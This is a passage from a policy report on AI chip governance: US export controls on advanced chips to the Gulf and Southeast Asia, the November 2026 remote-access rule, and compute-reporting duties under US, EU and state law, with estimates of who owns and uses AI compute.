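Limits set as percentages favor companies that already have many chips. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google could have put about 350,000 H100-equivalents in one middle-group country, and CoreWeave about 60,000. To check compliance, officials would also have needed to know how many chips each company had in the United States, because the limit depended on the company's total.

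This approach was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the export control agency BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Some prominent American technology companies had criticized the rule, while other AI companies supported it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

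The rescission also ended a program that gave foreign data centers advance approval to receive chips, though a more general program for approved users survives, according to National Law Review. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required an approved company to have a good record, or a credible plan, on physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and human rights. The company and its parent also had to have no ties to the military and intelligence users that the export rules restrict. US law generally keeps individual export licenses confidential, so outsiders can examine public standards like these much more easily than the terms of a particular deal.

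### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2024 it formed a partnership with Microsoft that included what Microsoft (2024) called a "binding agreement". Despite its name, this Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers cybersecurity, data protection, export controls and responsible AI, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans*.

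Microsoft then brought chips into the UAE under its own export licenses. Licenses from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, and in September 2025 the Trump administration cleared the equivalent of 60,400 more, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. The older A100 has a little under a third of the H100's rated speed, so the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s, less than 1% of Microsoft's stock at the end of 2025. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have allowed Microsoft roughly 240,000.

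The second shipment consists of GB300s, Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips. If Microsoft converted them to A100 equivalents using the performance measure in US export rules, the 60,400 figure would represent only about 5,600 GB300s, or fewer than 80 racks. It is also unclear whether 60,400 is the number added or the new total. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* says the new licenses nearly tripled Microsoft's computing power in the country, which fits a new total of 60,400. Adding 60,400 to the earlier chips would nearly quadruple it.

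Microsoft says it received the earlier licenses largely because it worked to meet strong conditions on cybersecurity, national security and other technology matters. The licenses are an example of the argument for large buyers, since Washington held an American company responsible for chips in a country where it was less willing to license a local owner. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that G42 had made "enormous progress" in setting up the systems it needed to comply with US law and that direct access to the best chips would be "part of G42's future".

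Smith had a conflict of interest in judging G42. Microsoft owns part of the company, and he sits on its board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). A report of a serious breach by G42 would hurt Microsoft's investment as well as its partner. Heim and colleagues worried about the same conflict when cloud companies invest in AI developers.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain

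In May 2025, G42, OpenAI, Oracle and several other companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, the cluster could run about 410,000 GB300s if the full gigawatt went to IT equipment. This is an estimate of planned capacity, not of chips delivered.

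Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, also started in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to buy chips themselves, so the US was no longer relying only on American cloud companies to hold them. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. By the measure in the export rules, each allowance equals about 120,000 H100s, several times what Microsoft had licenses for in the UAE two months earlier.

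It went much further for the UAE in July 2026. The rule in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies receive advanced chips without a license. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can also do so, along with their subsidiaries, as can G42 and a related company, Core42. Other companies can apply to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days.

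| Project | Chips | Owner or operator | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | 81,900 A100-equivalents if the two licensed amounts add up | Microsoft | No license needed |
| Stargate UAE | Planned room for about 410,000 GB300s | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | No license needed for any of the three, but G42's approval is temporary |
| G42's own purchases | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents authorized in 2025 | G42 | No license needed until 6 April 2027 |
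| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents authorized in 2025 | Humain | Licenses still needed |

The July rule does not limit the number of chips that companies on the list can receive without a license. It also sets no standards for guarding the site, vetting staff or letting inspectors in, although a company may have accepted such terms in a separate agreement. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods the rule covers. Officials normally set conditions when they grant a license, so they lose that chance for chips exported under the rule.

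License-free shipments are still subject to some controls. Every end user has to be on the list, and the general bans on prohibited users and uses still apply. The government's own approval doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they have to apply again. This condition is unusual because it encourages a foreign chip owner to place itself under American law. But the rule does not specify what counts as becoming a US company. American courts could summon a new parent company in Delaware, but the managers, records and machines could all stay in Abu Dhabi.

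As part of the deal, the UAE also reaffirmed a commitment to match its chip-related projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* notes that Saudi Arabia did not receive the same export status. The Saudi AI company Humain therefore still has to ask Washington for permission to buy chips, and US officials can change the terms with each request.

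### After a breach

If a banned company gained access to 5,000 chips that Microsoft ran in Abu Dhabi, US investigators could demand records from Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State, question its managers and fine it. They could also threaten its exports to every other country where it needs a license. Microsoft could close the customer's account remotely during the investigation.

If G42 owned and ran the chips, BIS could remove it from the list of approved companies or put it on the Entity List. That would cut off new chips and many spare parts, but the machines would stay in Abu Dhabi and could keep running. Investigators would need help from G42 or the UAE government to get most of the evidence.

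An American operator is therefore much easier to punish, and probably quicker to act. But at a site abroad, the host government has power over the land, the electricity and the border, so it could stop Microsoft from removing its equipment. Microsoft would also be reporting on itself, and might lose a good deal of business by doing so promptly.

Responsibility for Stargate UAE is harder to assign because G42 builds the site while two American companies, Oracle and OpenAI, operate it. G42 might be at fault if an intruder got in through a badly guarded door, but a fake customer account would more likely be Oracle's or OpenAI's responsibility. The July rule determines which companies may receive chips, but it does not make any one company responsible for the whole site. An official would want a single company to accept that responsibility in writing before the chips arrived.

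### Renting instead of buying

Conditions on who owns a chip do little to limit who uses it over the internet. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. According to a lawyer's account in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers.

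BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the site provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware that this is very likely.

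The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation.

The calculation uses the chip's peak rated speed. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so the result is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the limit allows 757 H100s.

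| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia's B200 and B300 are the Blackwell chips inside the GB200 and GB300 systems. The limit allows three full racks of 72 B300s each, which total 11.7 million TPP, but not four.

The limit is low. The Diffusion Rule let a customer receive more than twice as much without a license, 26.9 million TPP a year. Even at full theoretical speed, 757 H100s would need over four years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 15 days for one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit therefore covers projects much smaller than those that usually raise concerns about frontier AI.

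The total covers linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources or work as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Frankfurt from one cloud that runs them together, it would exceed the limit. If it rented 700 from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips, but each operator would see an amount below the limit. Using the chips together for one job might link the sites under the rule, but an operator unaware of the other nine would have trouble noticing.

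Some lawyers also describe the total as the computing power a site provides to restricted *companies*, while others describe it as the amount provided to *a* restricted company. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit together, but none would come close alone. Data center operators have good reason to ask BIS which reading is right.

### Checks on a customer's customers

A chip seller has to find out whom a foreign data center serves. The seller is supposed to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, and the seller ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use.

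The rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company in Singapore could therefore create a problem for its cloud provider by training a model for a firm in Beijing, even if nobody in China logged in to the machines.

The duty continues after delivery. If an operator starts providing more than the permitted amount to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorization, even if the operator was not involved in the original import. Suppliers must tell their buyers about this. Operators that already provide such services must get a license within 90 days to continue. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives 19 November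 as the scheduled date for the rule's publication and entry into force, which would make the deadline 17 February 2027.

The one exception covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shopping site's recommendations. The supplier has to file details with BIS, and the system must not generate anything new. Chips used to recommend videos could be switched to training a chatbot the same day, so an operator that relies on the exception has to know how the chips are being used as well as who the customer is.

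A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. So a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for BIS to approve its chips, while Microsoft can receive the same chips in Malaysia without a license. The exemption makes it easier for officials to track the chips, but also gives customers in those countries a reason to rent from an American hyperscaler.

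The hyperscalers don't get a similar exemption from the limit on remote access. The limit also applies to foreign data centers run by American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and to the companies on the UAE's license-free list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). G42 can receive as many chips as it can buy, but it can't rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without the US government's permission.

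The largest gap in the November rule is within the United States. A chip in Virginia has not left the country, so the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents it. The US government could decide that American operators are easier to supervise, but the rule doesn't make them check their domestic customers.

### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about whether BIS had the power to issue all of this rule. For years, BIS had told cloud companies that only letting customers use their computers was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote use, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

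BIS answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS relies partly on a 2023 restriction on sending chips to another country "for" a company headquartered in China. It now says this restriction already applied if a Chinese company bought the chips or rented more than half of a data center's computing power. It tells companies that may have broken it to report themselves.

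The old and new tests can give different results. If a data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rental totals 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but it falls under the old restriction because it is 60% of the site. If a site with 100,000 H100s rents 800 to the same company, the rental exceeds the new limit even though it is less than 1% of the site's capacity.

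The government has a strong case when it restricts a sale because the seller knows how the buyer will use the chips, since export rules have long worked that way. Its case is weaker when a foreign company bought its chips legally years ago and takes on a new customer. BIS can reply that its regulations already treat a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. But the customer never receives the chip, and BIS's earlier advice treated that as decisive. The claim that some rentals were illegal all along is especially hard on companies that followed that advice.

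An operator that expects to win in court may still comply, because it will want more chips from Nvidia and BIS has threatened future export restrictions against operators that continue without a license.

Disagreement within the government could also weaken the rule. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies. Another administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

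### Could export conditions cover AI safety?

Officials already use export conditions for more than keeping chips from unauthorized users. The standards for approved data centers covered human rights, the UAE deal included investment in the United States, and the agreement between Microsoft and G42 covers responsible AI. In January 2026 BIS set detailed terms for certain chip exports to China. An independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

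The Diffusion Rule made part of the argument for a safety condition by warning that advanced models could help people without expert knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also cited a presidential memorandum which said that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. The law allows export controls for national security and foreign policy purposes. A requirement to test whether models can help make biological weapons would fit those purposes fairly well, but a requirement to test a chatbot for bad financial advice would not.

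Security conditions such as good locks, staff checks and cybersecurity already make it harder to steal a model's weights, whatever the official reason for requiring them. But someone could still train a dangerous model in a perfectly guarded data center. To address that risk, the license would need a condition about the model itself, such as testing it before release or reporting serious incidents.

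A safety rule could be modeled on the November rule, which adds up computing power across linked sites and requires suppliers to ask about the people training models there, but with a higher limit. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 13,000 H100s at full speed. Those chips total about 206 million TPP, 17 times the remote-access limit. Real training is less efficient and would need more chips, so a limit of 200 million TPP should cover most attempts to finish such a run in three months. The chips licensed to Microsoft in the UAE total about 410 million TPP if the two licensed amounts don't overlap.

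An official could then require the data center's operator to obtain proof of safety tests before renting out that much capacity for training. The operator would know the size of the rental but might not know whether the tests were adequate. BIS specializes in exports, so it would need help from people who understand AI models. It would also need a way to check that customers who claimed to be running an existing model were not training a new one.

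The July rule makes such a condition harder to introduce in the UAE, because the companies most likely to train large models there no longer need a license. The government could instead require safety tests for a place on the approved list. BIS already considers a company's ability to comply and its past record when deciding whether to add it. A natural time to try this would be April 2027, when G42's approval expires.

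There is little sign that it does. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule because it thought the rule would stifle innovation. When the administration restricted remote access in November 2026, President Trump said selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Buyers might also choose Chinese chips if American ones came with too many obligations, though this matters less while American chips are much better.

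American developers could also easily avoid a safety duty in export licenses. OpenAI could train its next model in Texas and send only the finished system to Abu Dhabi. Controls on model weights might have covered that system, but BIS rescinded them with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. No export condition governs what xAI trains at Colossus 2 near Memphis, which has an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, far more computing power than all the chips Washington had authorized for Microsoft, G42 and Humain in the Gulf by the end of 2025.

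## What owners of large computing capacity must report to governments

A company does not need an export license to install chips in its own country, so a government that wants to know about those chips needs another legal power. Lawmakers can require reports on computing clusters or on AI models. Under the first approach, an owner reports when it acquires a large enough cluster, regardless of the planned use, and officials get a list of sites and capacities. Under the second, a developer reports when it trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and officials mostly learn about safety plans, test results and accidents. In December 2026, nearly all the AI reporting duties in force concerned models. The United States had briefly tried to collect both kinds of report.

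### The 2023 order and the proposed quarterly reports

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests.

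The reporting duty for models applied above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty for clusters applied to machines in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department could change these thresholds, and it needed to clarify at least one of them because the order didn't specify the number of bits per operation. The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at 16 bits, but only about 50,000 at 8 bits.

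Commerce began in January 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September 2024, its export control agency, BIS, proposed regular reports, according to the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to tell BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop.

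The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Several buildings with fast enough links could therefore have counted as one cluster, so it would have been harder to stay under the limit by dividing chips among buildings.

BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If it covered 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time. This supports the argument that reporting takes little staff time when there are few owners.

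However, the proposal had gaps as a register of chips. The four topics that BIS had to ask about all concerned models or their safety. BIS could have added questions about each cluster's location and size, as the order intended, but the rule did not require it to. The rule also covered the foreign branches of American companies but apparently not subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a company could have left out a cluster held through a Singapore subsidiary.

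### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis for both duties was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the military and other parts of national defense. It authorizes the government to demand reports and records and to inspect premises. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company the size of Google, so the main deterrent is the prison term its managers could face.

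The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, criticized the order for relying on a Cold War defense law when many of its concerns, such as discrimination and job losses, had little to do with defense. BIS answered in its proposal that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The agency said the government therefore needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable enough for defense work.

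BIS's answer is convincing for clusters, because the act expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense, and a count of large AI clusters is a reasonable part of such a study. It is less convincing for a permanent duty to hand over the safety tests of every very large model, including those nobody plans to sell to the military, so a court could reject that duty while accepting the reporting of clusters.

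According to Mondaq, President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the proposal, so no court had to decide the question. The revocation left in place the act and a 2012 order that had delegated the act's information powers to Commerce. As long as Congress keeps renewing the act, a president could probably ask for cluster reports again without a new law.

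Ansari thinks the episode showed that governments can administer reporting duties based on computing power. That seems likely, but the evidence is one survey and a proposal. Ansari also acknowledges that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead the government.

The Trump administration has since preferred voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government asks developers of the most advanced models for a short review period before release. The order disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance approval for models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order responded to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, so the officials involved focus more on a model's capabilities than on the location of its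 developer's chips.

### What the European Union learns

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It then has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents.

The provider must also keep technical documentation that includes how much computing was used in training. The Commission can demand this documentation, ask for other information it needs to check compliance, and evaluate the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of the American states.

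The Commission can therefore learn how much computing went into a model, and it might learn where the model was trained if it needs that to check compliance. But the provider does not have to declare how many chips it owns, and a cloud company that offers no models of its own has nothing to notify under these provisions. The EU collects figures on data centers' energy use under a separate directive, which does not require a count of AI chips.

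### What the American states learn

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements and must publish a safety framework covering topics such as outside assessments, internal governance and the protection of unreleased weights. Before releasing a model, a developer must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risks, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*.

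Large developers report some information only to the state of California. They normally send its Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The summaries help the state follow an integrated firm because they cover models it never sells, but they don't show how many chips the firm has or where they are.

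An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on computing providers as well. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Legislators narrowed SB 53 further to meet objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, among other changes listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

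Illinois adopted the kind of audit that California dropped. Its SB 315 will require large developers to have their compliance independently checked every year from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An auditor in Illinois may well see computing records while checking whether a developer has followed its safety framework, but the state would learn whether the developer complied, which concerns its models rather than its computing capacity.

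The states and the EU have good reasons to regulate models. The harms they worry about come from what a model does, and a developer that rents all its chips can cause as much harm as one that owns them. A register of chips would not replace safety tests, but it would give officials a list of machines to ask about. Officials who see only model reports have to trust developers to disclose that a model exists.

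### Malaysia's plan for chip imports

Malaysia's government may soon know more about the chips in its country than the US government knows about those in the United States. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The requirement was announced but not yet in force, and its value will depend on details such as how large a site must be to report and whether operators must list serial numbers.

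Malaysian officials had no import permits to consult in the Megaspeed case. A disclosure duty would give them a chip count for each site, which they could check against the power data. By Epoch AI's method, if an operator declares 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300-generation chips at a data center, the site's IT load should be about 24 megawatts when all of them are busy. If the load never exceeds 15 megawatts, nearly 4,000 chips could be idle, not yet installed, or at another location. Inspectors would then have a reason to visit, and if the operator had reported serial numbers, they could check the chips on site against that list.

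Import figures would not include chips that a company buys from another owner inside Malaysia. The government would also need reports of exports and resales, or its totals would soon be wrong. With those reports as well, Malaysia could keep a fairly complete register of accelerators using only domestic law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

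Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, did not sign the agreement. Together they held about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their absence makes sense in an agreement about developing advanced AI, but it would be a serious gap in one about tracking chips. Even for Google and Meta, a report to an auditor or a board committee does not add any sites to a government's list.

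### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any bill that would make frontier AI safety duties mandatory nationwide. The most developed was the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It was one of 11 bills that he and Representative Lori Trahan made from a draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

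Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by training computation above 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers that have earned and spent more over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
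| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework and annual audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

A developer falls into either group only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would avoid these heavier duties. It would still have to publish information and report incidents from the day its training passed the threshold, because those duties apply regardless of revenue, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The top group would probably contain about five companies. Congress could therefore place its heaviest duties on a few firms, as supporters of compute-based oversight recommend, but it would select them by their models, revenue and spending rather than their chips.

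The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To confirm that the developer had complied, inspectors would need to know where it was running the model. A register of computing clusters would give them a list of places to check.

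Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build new models, and it would override only state laws that are less strict. Three other House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states go further, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic had also given members of Congress a private draft of its own bill. It would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

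Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities, and a Republican president can veto any that pass.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Outsiders could then learn more about firms that now own both. If Google had to separate its data centers from its Gemini models, for example, the new companies would bill each other, and an official could compare their records. However, the framework does not define an AI company, so it is unclear how it would divide a firm like Google. Congress could also require a quarterly report,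 which would be much cheaper than breaking up some of the world's largest companies to get this information.

### An example: 100,000 new chips in Ohio

Suppose an integrated firm plans to switch on 100,000 self-designed chips at its own site in Ohio on 1 June 2027. It will use them only for internal research. Each chip is as fast as Google's TPUv7, so the cluster can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, more than twice the threshold in the 2023 order.

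The quarterly rule that BIS proposed would have required the firm to notify the agency by 15 January, four and a half months before it switched on the chips. The table compares this rule with the other regimes, assuming the firm is large enough to face the strictest requirements.

| Regime | Who must hear about the chips | Who must hear if they train a very large model |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 (never in force) | BIS, by 15 January 2027 | BIS, in the quarterly notice before the run |
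| US federal law in December 2026 | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | The Commission, within two weeks, if the firm will offer the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The state, through a summary of internal risks every three months and incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | The state, within 72 hours of a safety incident |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Nobody | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
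| Malaysia's plan | Nobody, because the site is in Ohio | Nobody |
| White House accord | Nobody in government | The firm's auditor and board, if it has signed |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced | Nobody | The public and an outside assessor, with incident reports to the government |

Customs, the electricity supplier and the permit office might each have some record of the project, but none of these records would show an American official how many chips are in Ohio. If the firm sent the chips to its own data center in Malaysia instead, BIS would get monthly reports.

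The model duties also would not necessarily apply once the chips were running. At full speed, a single training run on the whole cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 hours and 10²⁶ in about five days. But researchers often run many smaller experiments instead. If they divided the cluster among 100 separate models and trained each on 1,000 chips for 30 days, each model would use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The firm would not have to report any of the models, even though together they would use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the American threshold.

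A duty to report clusters would cover the chips however the researchers divided them, but the firm could avoid the 2023 version by spreading its chips across several sites. If it put 20,000 chips in each of five data centers, each site would have a maximum of about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 9.2 × 10¹⁹ if officials counted 8-bit operations, both below the threshold of 10²⁰. The 2024 proposal would have added the sites together only if links of more than 300 gigabits per second connected them. A government that wanted to know how much computing power a company holds would do better to set the threshold on the company's total and ask for a list of sites.

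## Knowing what the chips are used for

A complete list of a company's sites and chips would show officials where its computing power is, but not what it is used for. The uses are least clear at the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count. They rent chips to cloud customers, supply their own AI laboratories, and run AI features in products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is unclear which of these uses takes the most computing power.

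### Owners and users

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate is tentative, partly because nobody outside the industry knows how long new chips wait to be installed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. These three companies and the laboratories at Google and Meta, the five developers with the most computing power, probably used less than half of the total.

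The table compares Epoch AI's later estimates of what each developer used with what its company owned, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Used, December 2025 | 90% range | Owned by its company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.3 |
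| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.55 |

An official who looked only at chip ownership would rank Google far ahead and might leave OpenAI off the list. Measured by compute used, OpenAI was probably slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, although the estimated ranges overlap too much to be sure. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses, such as recommendations. At Meta, according to outside estimates for mid-2025, about half the chips were used for recommendations and half for advanced AI.

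Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies heavily on power capacity and spending. Its estimates also depend on who counts as the user. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, for example, OpenAI earns some of the revenue but can't move those chips to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, how these arrangements are counted may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

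The user can also change while the owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second. An official relying on a list of owners would have kept asking xAI about models that Anthropic was training or running.

### What an operator can see

A cloud company can learn a lot about a job without reading the customer's code or data. Its billing records show the maximum amount of computing the customer could have done, but not whether the customer ran one large job or thousands of small ones.

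Power use and network traffic help distinguish a large training run from a chatbot service. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of linked chips, fairly constant activity, regular traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load depends on how many are active. The six cloud companies that Heim and colleagues interviewed said providers often already collect this kind of information to make their services run better.

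Training also makes power use rise and fall about once a second, because in each step the chips calculate together and then exchange results. Inference lacks this regular pattern because requests join and leave the queue at every step, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The synchronized peaks in training also affect how many servers engineers can add. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that training clusters had only about 3% of their power capacity to spare for extra servers, while inference clusters had about 21%.

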